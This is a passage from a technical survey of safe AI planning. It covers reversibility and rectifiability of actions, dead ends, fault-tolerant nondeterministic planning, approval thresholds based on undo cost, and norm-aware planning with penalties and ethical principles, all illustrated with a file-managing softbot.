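The same problem arose with cloud computing, where administrators can cause a lasting outage by using an operation they cannot undo. An earlier team had encoded 35 operations of Amazon's cloud service as planning actions and built its own checker. A stopped virtual machine never has an internet address attached, but the description of the start command omitted this. The checker therefore also checked stopped machines that had an address, and wrongly reported that starting a machine was irreversible. Daum and colleagues' program works out such facts automatically, but the earlier checker needed somebody to add the missing preconditions by hand. It then found only one irreversible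 operation, creating an autoscaling group.

An administrator can lose data even when an action is classed as undoable. The encoding describes each resource's status, connections and attributes. If it has no fluent for what is stored on a virtual disk, an undo plan may recreate the disk without restoring its contents.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. A reversible action can't lead to one unless the agent was already in a dead end. If a plan existed before the action, the agent can undo the action and then follow that plan. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, use the special case in which every action has a single inverse. Under some mild technical conditions, such a problem contains no dead ends if it has a solution.

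Planners look for dead ends because searching beyond one is wasted work. Deciding whether a state is a dead end is as hard as planning, so they use quicker tests that detect only some dead ends. In a common test, the planner treats actions as if they never make anything false. Facts then only accumulate, and the planner can quickly list everything that could become true. If part of the goal is missing from the list, the state is a dead end.

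Suppose the goal is on-tape(paper.tex) and the softbot has just deleted the only copy of the file. Only backup(paper.tex) can achieve the goal, and it requires the file to exist. Only retrieve(paper.tex) can restore the file, and it requires the tape copy. Neither fact ever enters the list, so the planner can immediately conclude that the goal is unreachable. This kind of reasoning also accounts for 99% of the cases in which Daum and colleagues' planner proved that an action was not rectifiable, while the other 1% required a search.

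The test misses dead ends caused by using up a resource. If the tape has room for one more file and the goal is to have both paper.tex and data.csv on it, the goal is unreachable. The test doesn't detect this because it ignores that the first backup fills the last space. The traps described in the previous section can catch this case.

### Why a dead end is not the same as harm

A dead end prevents the agent from reaching its goal, which may have little to do with what the user values. If the goal is *space* alone, the disk domain has no dead ends that the softbot can reach, because whenever *space* is false there is still a file left to delete. A test for dead ends would therefore not stop the softbot from destroying all three files, even though the tape copy would then be the user's only remaining data.

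The test can even favour the wrong action. Suppose the user wants *space* but wants no copy of her unpublished paper on tape. No action in the domain erases a tape copy, so backup(paper.tex) leads to a dead end. Deleting the paper with rm(paper.tex) reaches the goal in one step. A planner that avoids dead ends will avoid the backup and may well choose the deletion.

Reversibility is a closer measure of harm than dead ends are because it doesn't depend on the goal, but it can also mislead. An agent that stops a web server can start it again and may return the model to exactly the same state as before, but this doesn't help the customers who couldn't use the site in the meantime. Conversely, an agent may be unable to undo a backup or a printout that does no damage.

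Even so, reversibility could be a useful default where nobody has written down what counts as harm. A softbot that never took an irreversible action could free space by deleting log.old, which has a copy, or by compressing data.csv. It would leave the other two files alone. It would also refuse to back them up, because it could not remove the copies afterwards. If log.old and the compress command were unavailable, it would have no way to free space, even though backing up a file before deleting it would be safe.

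Rectifiability works better in this case. The softbot may make a backup, because nothing that was true has become false. It may then delete the file, because it can retrieve the file from the backup, but it may not delete a file that has no copy. The rule "take no action that you cannot rectify" therefore allows the same four plans as Weld and Etzioni's tape rule, although nobody has told the softbot that tape copies matter.

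The rule also prevents losses that build up over several steps. If each action is reversible in the state where the agent takes it, the agent can undo the whole sequence in reverse order. Daum and colleagues use this argument to prove that an agent can always return to its initial state if and only if it can undo every action. The same argument applies to rectifiable actions as long as extra facts never interfere. The argument also requires that nobody else interferes. If Sam wipes the tape after the softbot has deleted paper.tex, the deletion becomes permanent.

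A more basic difficulty is that both definitions depend on the choice of fluents. A Unix shell usually keeps a history of the user's commands. If the model included that history, no command would be reversible, since undoing one adds further entries. Rectifiability allows the extra entries because they only add facts. But it also allows an action that makes a private file readable to everyone, if the model records this as the new fact "public". If the model instead has the fact "private", which the action makes false, the agent must be able to restore it, so rectifiability protects the author only under this second model. A robot that learns from experience what it can reset, like those of Eysenbach and colleagues, does not need fluents chosen by hand.

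A designer can also allow irreversible actions only in certain situations instead of banning them. Daum and colleagues cite a 1997 planner for autonomous spacecraft that could take irreversible actions only to repair failures. This rule makes sense for a spacecraft, where inaction after a failure may be fatal. On a shared disk, whether it makes sense would depend on what the softbot treats as a failure.

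### When the undo sequence may fail

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the definitions to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after each outcome, the agent has some chance of getting back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the agent is sure to get back eventually, though it may have to retry failed attempts.

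They give the example of airing a room, which opens the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nobody can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. Suppose instead that the window can break only in a draught, when the door is open. If the door was closed before the airing, the agent can close it again first and then close the window safely. The door may fail to close, but the agent can keep trying. Airing the room is then strongly reversible, but only if the agent closes the door before the window.

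An action is irreversible if it has any possible outcome that the agent can never reverse, however unlikely that outcome is. Closing the window in a draught is therefore irreversible, even if the window hardly ever breaks.

Med and colleagues tested the actions in 20 benchmark domains for a single undo policy that works in every state. In an average domain, about a third of the actions were irreversible everywhere, and a further 35% were at least weakly reversible. The tests could not classify the remaining 32%, partly because they search only for policies that use the fluents in the action's precondition.

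### The cost of going back

A reversible action may still be a bad idea if recovery takes a lot of time or money. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore give each action a cost and ask how much undoing it would cost. Their weak budget is the cost of the cheapest successful recovery from the most expensive outcome. Their strong budget is the cost of recovery if everything goes as badly as possible.

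They illustrate this with a shopping agent that has an item in its cart and places an order. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1.

| Outcome of placing the order | Steps back to having the item in the cart | Cost if all goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | cancel, search, add to cart | 3 |
| Already shipped | return, search, add to cart | 12 |

The weak budget is 12. The strong budget has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it to the cart, and the agent then has to search again. By contrast, adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because the agent can remove the item if the action succeeds or repeat its search if it fails.

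Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act without approval when the action's strong budget is small, and otherwise ask a person to approve the action. In their example, a shopping agent could fill the cart by itself but might need approval to place an order. This division seems sensible, and it does not require the user to list dangerous actions in advance.

However, the order's budget is unlimited because recovery must restore the earlier state exactly. A user who regrets a purchase wants her money back and probably doesn't care whether the item is in her cart again. If recovery ended with the return, it would cost at most 10. A cost-sensitive version of rectifiability would fit this case better, though somebody would have to specify which parts of the earlier state matter.

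Budgeting the undo cost of each action also does little to limit the total over a long task. If an agent takes 50 actions and each costs up to 10 to undo, undoing all of them could cost 500, but an agent that checks only the next action against its limit would never ask for approval.

The suggested rule could also cause too many requests. Canonaco and colleagues examined 1,871 actions from the benchmarks Med and colleagues had used, and gave each action a weight of 1.

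| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Recovery certain, with a limit on its cost | 383 |
| Recovery certain eventually, with no limit found | 506 |
| Recovery possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible in every state | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

Only the first group, about a fifth of the actions, would qualify for use without approval. These actions were easy to undo, with a median cost of 1. Nearly all of the second group came from a single air-travel domain, so the proportions could be quite different in other domains. The restricted search may also have missed lower-cost ways to recover. But if an agent asked its user about the other four-fifths, she would probably start to approve its requests without reading them.

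## Plans that tolerate uncertain outcomes

In the disk domain, the command backup(paper.tex) always puts a copy on tape, but a real tape drive sometimes fails. Nondeterministic planning does not assume that each action has one known effect. An action's description lists its possible outcomes, usually without probabilities, and the agent observes which one occurred before it acts again. The planner therefore searches for a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

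Suppose a failed backup changes nothing. The user wants to free space without losing any files, so her goal is that *space* be true and every file be on disk or on tape.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies plans by how strongly they guarantee reaching the goal.

| Kind | Condition | Formula | Example |
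|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some execution reaches the goal | EF goal | Run backup(paper.tex) once, then rm(paper.tex) |
| Strong cyclic | From every state the plan can lead to, some execution reaches the goal | AG EF goal | Repeat backup(paper.tex) until there is a copy, then run rm(paper.tex) |
| Strong | Every execution reaches the goal | AF goal | Run rm(log.old) |

In the formulas, E means "on some execution", A "on every execution", F "at some point" and G "at every point". Every strong plan is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is also weak.

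The weak plan in the table works if the backup succeeds, but if the backup fails, the next command destroys the only copy of the paper. The strong cyclic plan deletes the paper only once a copy exists, and until then it can always retry the backup. The plan to delete log.old is strong because a copy of the file is already on tape and rm cannot fail in this model.

A softbot makes the mistake in the weak plan only if it ignores the result of the backup. A failed backup leaves the state unchanged, so a policy that chooses actions based on the current state runs the backup again. This works only if the softbot can see the result. If the drive fails silently, the softbot has to read the tape back to tell whether to repeat the backup or delete the file.

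### The fairness assumption

A strong cyclic plan could repeat the backup forever. Planners rule this out by assuming fairness, which means that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) explains that strong cyclic policies correspond to reaching the goal with probability one. If each backup has a 60% chance of success, the first ten attempts all fail about once in 10,000 times, and the probability that no attempt ever succeeds is zero. That probability is also zero if the chance of success is only 0.1%, although the softbot then needs 1,000 attempts on average. The Electric Elves algorithm would still count such a goal as unmet.

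However, the chance of success must not keep shrinking. Suppose the drive wears out, so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 and each later attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before. Every attempt could succeed, but there is about a 58% chance that none will.

If the drive is already broken, the fairness assumption is false. The model still lists success as a possible outcome, so the softbot repeats the backup indefinitely. The paper is safe, but the user never gets her space. A designer can limit the number of attempts, as long as the softbot then stops and reports the problem. If it went on to the deletion instead, the paper would be lost.

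### Finding a strong plan

A smaller domain that contains only paper.tex and the commands backup and rm can show how the algorithms work. It has four states that matter. In "unsaved", the start state, the paper is only on disk. In "saved", it is on disk and on tape. In "moved", the goal state, it is only on tape and there is free space. In "lost", it is on neither disk nor tape.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
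|---|---|---|
| unsaved | backup | unsaved, saved |
| unsaved | rm | lost |
| saved | backup | saved |
| saved | rm | moved |

To find a strong plan, the planner works backwards from the goal. Let *T*₀ be the set of goal states. At each step the planner adds the states in which some action is certain to lead into the set it already has:

*T*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*ᵢ ∪ {*s* : some action executable in *s* has all its outcomes in *T*ᵢ}.

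The algorithm records an action for each state it adds to the set, and these state-action pairs form the policy. From a state added at step n, the agent needs n actions in the worst case to reach the goal.

Here *T*₀ contains only "moved". The planner adds "saved", because rm leads from there only to "moved". It cannot add "unsaved", because the backup may leave the system in "unsaved", which is not yet in the set, and rm leads from there to "lost". The set stops growing without including the start state, so there is no strong plan. The full disk domain has a strong plan, because rm(log.old) reaches the goal in a single step.

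Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *Principles of AI Planning*, compare strong planning to a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. In the small domain, the opponent can make every backup fail. If the formula required only one outcome to be in *T*ᵢ instead of all, the same procedure would find weak plans, which succeed if the opponent cooperates.

### Finding a strong cyclic plan

For strong cyclic plans, the planner can start with all the state-action pairs and eliminate the bad ones. It repeats two tests until neither removes anything:

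1. Remove any pair that might lead to a state that is not a goal and has no remaining pair.
2. Remove any pair from which the agent could no longer reach the goal using the remaining pairs.

The first test removes rm in "unsaved", because it leads to "lost", where no action is possible. The other pairs pass both tests. The planner then keeps only actions that can bring the agent closer to the goal, which excludes making another backup in "saved". The resulting policy is to run backup in "unsaved" and rm in "saved".

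The tests have to be repeated because removing one pair can make another fail a test it passed earlier. Suppose a failed backup can also break the drive permanently. This adds a state, "broken", where the paper is on disk without a copy and further backups do nothing. In "broken", the first test removes rm and the second removes backup. In the next round, the first test removes backup in "unsaved", because it might lead to "broken", which has no remaining pair. The start then has no action left, so the planner reports that no strong cyclic plan exists.

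This report is more useful than an endless loop, but the planner can produce it only if somebody has included permanent breakdown in the model. The planner can then look for a plan that doesn't need the drive, such as compressing data.csv.

Some strong cyclic planners use strong steps where they can. The algorithm in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) works backwards from the goal, adding actions that might make progress only when no remaining action is certain to. It therefore returns a strong plan whenever one exists. In the full disk domain, it would plan to delete log.old or compress data.csv before it considered using an unreliable tape drive.

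### What the guarantee covers

All these guarantees concern only whether a plan reaches the goal. If the user asks for *space* alone, rm(paper.tex) is a strong plan because it always frees space. A plan that backs up the paper first is only strong cyclic, because the backup may fail. A planner that prefers strong plans will therefore rank deleting the paper without a backup above backing it up first.

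The examples so far avoided this problem by making the safety of the files part of the goal. That works for permanent losses, because no plan can reach the goal from a state in which the paper is lost. But it doesn't prevent temporary harm, such as making a private file readable to everyone for an hour. To prevent that, the user needs a trajectory constraint. Before running either algorithm, the planner can enforce the constraint by removing every state-action pair that might lead to a forbidden state.

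Enforcing the constraint does not require assuming fairness. If the planner removes every state-action pair that could lose a file, and the model lists every possible outcome, the softbot will not delete the paper, even if a broken drive keeps it from ever freeing any space.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, leave out the goal and ask only whether a policy can avoid certain "fail states". A state is unsafe if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding them. To find the unsafe states, a program starts with the set of fail states and repeatedly adds any state in which every action might lead into the set. The Electric Elves model propagates prohibitions backwards in much the same way.

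They also show that a strong cyclic planner can answer the question. Their translation adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action taken outside a fail state, and makes fail states inescapable. If a policy avoids the fail states, fairness ensures that it eventually reaches the artificial goal. A policy that might enter a fail state could get stuck there, so it is not strong cyclic.

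Schmalz and Jain want to test policies that an agent has learned, which come with no guarantee. The aim is to find the step at which a policy leaves a safe state and risks entering an unsafe one. In the small domain, that step is running rm in "unsaved". The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the state graph at worst, but it is too slow in practice because there are usually far too many unsafe states. Their algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it discovers unsafe states. It performed about as well as the best earlier method on that method's benchmarks, and far better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

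### Plans for a limited number of failures

A strong cyclic plan has to handle every combination of failures, and often no such plan exists. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, require only that a plan reach the goal if at most *n* actions fail. They argue that failures are usually rare but that almost any action can fail. Their example is a twin-engined aircraft, which can survive losing one engine but perhaps not both.

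Their method separates an action's normal effect from its failures and adds a failure counter to the state. Each failure raises the counter by one, and once it reaches *n*, the model allows no more failures. The algorithm for strong plans then works unchanged.

With *n* = 1, the small domain has a solution. In the model, the attempt after one failed backup is certain to succeed, so the planner can solve "unsaved with one failure" and then "unsaved with none". The plan is to run the backup, repeat it if it fails, and then delete the paper. If the second attempt also fails, the guarantee no longer applies, and a softbot that assumes success will destroy the paper. The softbot should therefore still check for the copy before deleting the paper.

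Repeating an action doesn't help when failures are permanent, so the system needs spare parts. A softbot with two tape drives can keep working if one breaks. Jensen and colleagues could include only two of the four original errors in a model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, because the electrical system had too little redundancy for a plan to survive the others.

Permanent failures also make the search harder, because recovery may have to start in a state far from the intended route. Jensen and colleagues therefore build a main plan and a recovery plan separately, both backwards from the goal. Their algorithm adds a step to the main plan only if the recovery plan already covers every way that step can fail. Otherwise it extends the recovery plan first. Only a version of this algorithm guided by distance estimates performed well on a model of a steel plant in Ghent, where a failure could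 permanently disable a machine.

Planning for a limited number of failures offers less protection as tasks get longer. If each attempt at a backup independently fails 1% of the time, a plan that makes one backup and tolerates one failure goes wrong about once in 10,000 times. If a task needs 50 backups, there is about a 9% chance that at least two fail on the first attempt alone. One remedy is to replan during execution, so that the softbot can prepare for further failures after dealing with one. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* combines a limit on failures with replanning in models that include probabilities, and reports that this can give near-optimal performance.

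### Current planners

Finding a strong plan is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The backward search is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can double with each added fluent. Cimatti and colleagues' planner, MBP, therefore processes sets of states instead of listing states individually.

*PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) presents PR2, which builds strong cyclic plans with the help of a classical planner. PR2 first plans as if the agent could choose the outcome of each action, which gives a weak plan. It then finds outcomes that this plan does not handle and plans again from each of them. If one leads to a dead end, PR2 rules out the action that risked it and revises the plan. In the small domain, the first plan is a successful backup followed by rm. The only other outcome is a failed backup, which returns the softbot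 to the start, where the plan already has an action. Assuming that the agent can choose outcomes is harmless here because PR2 does not execute any actions while it plans.

Muise and colleagues compared five planners on 800 problems in 18 domains, allowing each planner one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. They scored each planner by adding up the fraction of problems it solved in each domain, so the maximum score was 18.

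| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| PR2 | 17.75 |
| PRP, its predecessor | 13.65 |
| Paladinus | 11.34 |
| MyND | 10.33 |
| FOND-SAT | 8.23 |

For strong plans, *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) reports better results with a new version of the backward search. The 222 test problems covered eight domains and came from earlier evaluations of two other planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT. FONDANT solved at least as many problems as the other two planners in every domain, and more in some. It was slower than they were on small and medium-sized problems and faster on large ones.

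Like rectifiability, it relies on extra true fluents doing no harm when nothing requires them to be false. If the planner has solved the state in which paper.tex is on disk and on tape, it has also solved every state that contains those two facts, whatever has happened to the other files. The planner therefore needs to store only those two facts.

FONDANT also handles problems that have no strong plan, by finding a "best-effort" policy, which always exists. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well against every pattern of outcomes and better against some. FONDANT's policy follows a strong plan where there is one, and a weak plan where there is only a weak one. Where the goal is unreachable, the policy may do anything.

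A best-effort policy is a reasonable way to pursue a goal but a poor way to protect a file. Suppose the small domain also has archive(paper.tex), the one-step copy-and-delete command, which may delete the file without copying it. A strong cyclic planner rejects this command because it might lead to "lost". A best-effort policy may use it because it could succeed in a case where every ordinary backup would fail.

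Letting the softbot do anything when it can't reach its goal is even more dangerous. In "broken", it can no longer free space without loss, so a best-effort policy may delete the paper as readily as leave it alone. The user needs a separate constraint that still applies in such cases.

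## Planning under obligations and prohibitions

Most of the constraints described so far come from the person the softbot works for. On a shared disk, other people make rules too. Sam may forbid others to delete his files, the administrator may require a weekly backup, and a privacy law may require the organisation to erase a customer's records within a month. Multi-agent researchers call such rules norms. Norms often apply only in certain circumstances or until a deadline, and they can conflict because different people write them.

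People also break norms when obeying them seems worse. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues) mentions people who left home during a COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) describes a firefighting agent that must call for reinforcements before it enters a burning building. If the nearest fire station is far away, the agent may do better to go in at once, but a hard constraint would prevent this.

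### Obligations, prohibitions and sanctions

An obligation requires an agent to do something, and a prohibition forbids an agent to do something. Legal theory usually treats a prohibition of *A* as an obligation of not-*A*, as *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) explains. An agent cannot violate a permission, but a permission can show that no prohibition applies, as when Sam lets anyone delete his temporary files. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine, for violating a norm.

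Obligations usually need a deadline, because otherwise an agent could put them off forever. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines norms by the violations they lead to. An agent is forbidden to do φ if doing φ leads to a violation in every possible next state. It is obliged to do φ before δ if δ will eventually happen and the agent will then be in violation unless it has done φ. The definition also requires that no new violation of the same norm occur before δ, so one norm cannot impose two obligations with different deadlines at once. This makes it awkward to use one norm for a softbot that deletes two of Sam's files an hour apart and has a day to report each.

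Some duties, called contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after another duty has been violated. In a well-known example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A planner that enforces "always no fence" as a hard constraint discards every plan with a fence, so the rule about colour never applies.

Winikoff and colleagues write norms in ADICO, a five-part format. The table shows their train ticket example and a rule for the disk domain, both written in this format.

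| Part | Train ticket | Shared disk |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes: who the norm applies to | passengers | softbots |
| Deontic: must, must not or may | must | must not |
| Aim: an action or condition | have a valid ticket | delete another user's file |
| Condition: when it applies | when riding public transport | while logged in to the shared disk |
| Or else | pay a fine | notify the owner |

The "or else" is usually another norm, since a passenger can also refuse to pay the fine. The chain of norms ends with a punishment that somebody can impose by force.

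### Social laws

Some norms prevent agents from interfering with one another. For example, if softbots may not erase each other's tape copies, one cannot wipe a file that another has just moved to tape, so they can plan separately. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz called such restrictions social laws, and Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz later studied them in planning.

A law that is too strict can also block the agents. If no softbot may ever erase a copy, the tape eventually fills up and nobody can make backups. Whoever writes the law must foresee the conflict, whereas Klassen and colleagues penalise a plan for any listed goal that it makes unachievable for other agents.

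A social law restricts in advance what agents may do, but it does not by itself determine what an agent should do after breaking it.

### Making violations impossible or costly

Regimentation means making a violation impossible, and enforcement means leaving it possible but imposing a sanction. A road authority regiments the use of a lane by closing it, and enforces a speed limit with fines. Unix file permissions are a form of regimentation, because the system blocks commands that the user has no right to run.

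A planner can treat a norm as a hard constraint or penalize plans that violate it. *Planning in a normative system* considers both approaches, for norms about actions in a given context and for norms about sequences of states.

Panagiotidi's planner uses penalties. In her main example, an agent has to deliver two pizzas in a city. It must not drive the wrong way down a street, deliver late or exceed the speed limit. Late delivery brings 10 penalty points, and each of the other violations brings a fine of 30. The planner puts time, points and fines on a common scale and minimises their weighted sum.

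| Weights for time, points and fines | Time limits for the two deliveries | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 35 and 29 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 17 and 9 | wrong-way driving |
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 and 10 | wrong-way driving, speeding |
| 1, 1, 3 | 8 and 14.5 | late delivery |
| 13, 1, 2 | 10 and 7 | all three |

The agent obeys all the norms when it has enough time. When it is short of time, it breaks traffic law unless fines are weighted heavily enough that it prefers to be late. Panagiotidi calls these weights the agent's "character". The weights determine whether the agent endangers other drivers, who have no say in setting them.

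This version used temporal logic to rule out any plan that violated a norm and did not repair the violation in time. It was slow. Most runs had to allow for more than 100,000 states, some took five minutes, and some did not finish. Panagiotidi had to run parts of the rule set separately and compare the results by hand.

### Tracking a violation and its repair

A later version, which she reports is faster, encodes the norms in the planning domain and uses an existing planner, Metric-FF. *Reasoning over Norm Compliance via Planning* (Panagiotidi, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum, 2013) also describes a planner that searches for the most profitable plan when violations can activate repair norms.

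In the thesis, each norm has three conditions. The activating condition brings it into force, the maintenance condition must hold while it is in force, and the discharge condition ends it. In every state, the planner applies these rules:

- A norm is active if its discharge condition is false and either its activating condition is true or it was active in the previous state.
- A norm is violated if it is active and its maintenance condition is false.
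- A repair norm comes into force when the norm it repairs is violated now but was not violated in the previous state.

Suppose data.csv belongs to Sam, and a norm bans the softbot from deleting it while logged in to the shared disk. The ban's maintenance condition is that data.csv exists, and logging out discharges the ban. If the softbot violates the ban, a repair norm requires it to notify Sam.

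| After this step | Ban on deleting data.csv | Duty to notify Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Start, logged in | active | inactive |
| rm(data.csv) | active and violated | active |
| notify(Sam) | active and violated | discharged |
| log out | discharged | discharged |

A plan is acceptable if it reaches the goal and no norm is active at the end. If the softbot logs out without notifying Sam, the duty to notify him is still active, so the planner rejects the plan. A plan can therefore break the ban only if it fulfills the duty that follows. Panagiotidi does not allow a plan to violate the last norm in any chain of repairs, because the violation would otherwise have no consequences.

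She also offers a looser definition for norms that no longer apply once an agent has broken them. If a borrower fails to return a library book and then pays for it, nobody expects the book back. Under this definition, a plan may end with a norm still violated, but only if the agent has carried out the repair.

The bookkeeping makes more work for the planner, which must store several facts for every instance of every norm and check all of them at each step. A ban that covers a thousand of Sam's files has a thousand instances.

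### The disk domain with two owners

Now suppose there is no compress command, and the disk holds only the softbot's user's paper.tex and Sam's data.csv. A hard constraint forbids deleting paper.tex unless it has a copy on tape. A backup costs 10 because the tape is slow, any deletion costs 1, and logging out costs 0. The table shows the lowest-cost plan for freeing space, omitting the final logout step.

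| Treatment of Sam's file | Tape drive works | Tape drive is broken |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | rm(data.csv), cost 1 | rm(data.csv), cost 1 |
| Deletion impossible | backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex), cost 11 | no plan |
| Duty to notify, at a cost of 1 | rm(data.csv), notify(Sam), cost 2 | rm(data.csv), notify(Sam), cost 2 |
| Duty to notify, at a cost of 50 | backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex), cost 11 | rm(data.csv), notify(Sam), cost 51 |

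If the cost of sending the notice covers only the message itself, the softbot deletes Sam's data to avoid making a backup. To prevent this, the designer has to set the cost above 10, which means including Sam's loss in the cost of notifying him of it.

When the drive is broken, raising the penalty cannot stop the planner from violating the ban. The planning problem requires the goal to be true at the end, so penalties can only affect the ranking of plans that reach it. If every such plan violates the ban, the planner will violate it whether the penalty is 51 or 51 million. Weld and Etzioni did the opposite, giving dont-disturb constraints priority over the user's goal. Panagiotidi relies on the agent program that calls the planner to handle goals that would cause excessive violations.

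The designer could instead make free space a preference, as PDDL3 allows. With a weight of 30, this preference would not justify a violation that costs 51.

### Answer-set programs and ready-made plans

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) assigns values to goals as well as penalties to norms. It uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. Each set can describe one possible course of action.

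Here a norm is either an obligation or a prohibition, and it specifies the action that triggers it, the action it governs, a deadline and a penalty. When the triggering action occurs, the program makes a special fluent true. The agent violates an obligation if the fluent is still true when the deadline passes, and a prohibition if it begins the forbidden action while the fluent is true. The fluent also records the state that activated the norm, so two deletions create separate duties to notify Sam, each with its own deadline.

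Researchers also use answer-set methods to check whether an agent's actions comply with a policy. Gelfond and Lobo worked on this problem, and Inclezan and colleagues have since added penalties.

Many agent programs, such as BDI ("belief, desire, intention") agents, choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance rather than searching for plans. Winikoff and colleagues convert each norm into a goal with up to three such plans: one that complies with the norm, one that violates it, and one for when it does not apply. They then link this goal to the point where the norm matters, which for a train journey is wherever the agent can still buy a ticket. This method works with existing agent languages and lets the agent add a step, knowingly break the norm, or decide to walk instead.

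The approach has difficulty with prohibitions on conditions, such as being on a train without a ticket, because a BDI agent does not look ahead to check whether its actions will cause them. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition, here boarding without a ticket. On a disk, this would mean banning rm, but, as already noted, mv can destroy a file too.

### Judging a whole plan by ethical principles

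Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, test finished plans against general ethical principles rather than norms, which have to mention the conduct they govern. Someone gives each action and fact a positive number if it is morally good, a negative number if it is bad and zero if it is neutral. The model also includes automatic events, such as a runaway tram moving along its track.

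Their do-no-harm principle asks what would have happened if the agent had left out part of its plan. A plan π is permissible if

for every harmful fact *h* that is true at the end of π, *h* is still true at the end of every plan obtained by skipping some of the actions in π.

To show that an agent's plan caused harm, we may have to consider what would have happened if the agent had skipped several actions. Suppose a softbot deletes Sam's file by running `rm data.csv` and later runs `rm *` in the same directory. If it had skipped only one of these commands, the other would still have deleted the file. If it had skipped both, Sam would still have the file, which shows that the plan caused the loss.

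Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to two versions of the trolley problem. In the classical version, an agent can pull a lever to divert a tram from five people to one. In the footbridge version, it can stop the tram only by pushing a man off a bridge onto the track.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | yes | no |
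| Utilitarian | no reachable final state is better | yes | yes |
| Do-no-harm | skipping actions would not prevent any harm | no | no |
| Asimovian | no other plan would prevent any of the harms | no | no |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no harm is a means to the goal | yes | no |
| Double effect | it meets five conditions | yes | no |

The Asimovian principle forbids even doing nothing, because it applies to each death separately and some plan would have prevented each one. Doing nothing is always permissible under the do-no-harm principle.

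The principle of double effect allows some harm as a side effect of doing good. Suppose the plan is rm(data.csv), notify(Sam), and that free space is worth 5, losing the file is worth −3 and everything else is worth 0.

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | met, because both actions are neutral |
| The goal includes something good | met, because free space is worth 5 |
| The goal includes nothing bad | met |
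| No harm is a means to the goal | met, because removing the loss from the effects of rm would leave *space* true |
| The final state has positive value overall | met, because 5 − 3 = 2 |

Double effect therefore permits the plan, but do-no-harm forbids it because skipping rm would have saved the file. If the file were worth more than the space, the last condition would fail and double effect would also forbid the plan.

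The verdict on means and ends is questionable because rm frees the space by deleting the file, but the disk domain lists the two effects separately. Suppose another modeller writes that rm only removes the file, and that an automatic event then makes *space* true because the file is gone. There would be no free space without the loss, so the loss becomes a means to the goal and double effect forbids the plan. Both models predict the same final state but lead to opposite verdicts.

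*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) argues for building the doctrine into machines, partly because people seem to follow it. It cites a large study in which participants' choices in moral dilemmas agreed with the doctrine whatever their background. The study is evidence about how people judge such dilemmas, but a softbot would also need action descriptions that separate means from side effects the way people do.

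Lindner and colleagues also compare their do-no-harm principle with Weld and Etzioni's constraints. Unlike dont-disturb, do-no-harm permits temporary harm if the agent repairs it by the end. But it is stricter about harm that already exists at the start. Suppose everyone can read a private file, and the softbot protects it and then exposes it again. Dont-disturb allows this because the file was already exposed, but do-no-harm forbids it because skipping the last action would have left the file protected.

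These tests require very different amounts of computation.

| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan | What the check may have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time | each action once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | every subset of the plan's actions |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | every subset of the occurrences of an effect |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | what other plans could achieve |

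For a co-NP-complete problem, one counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are as hard as planning itself because they depend on whether a better or less harmful alternative exists. Dont-disturb is much easier to check because checking it only requires comparing states along the given plan.

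These results all concern judging a plan after a planner has produced it. Benninger's *Moral Planning* (2018) describes and evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy do-no-harm, so the planner does not have to keep proposing plans until one passes.

### Prices and refusals

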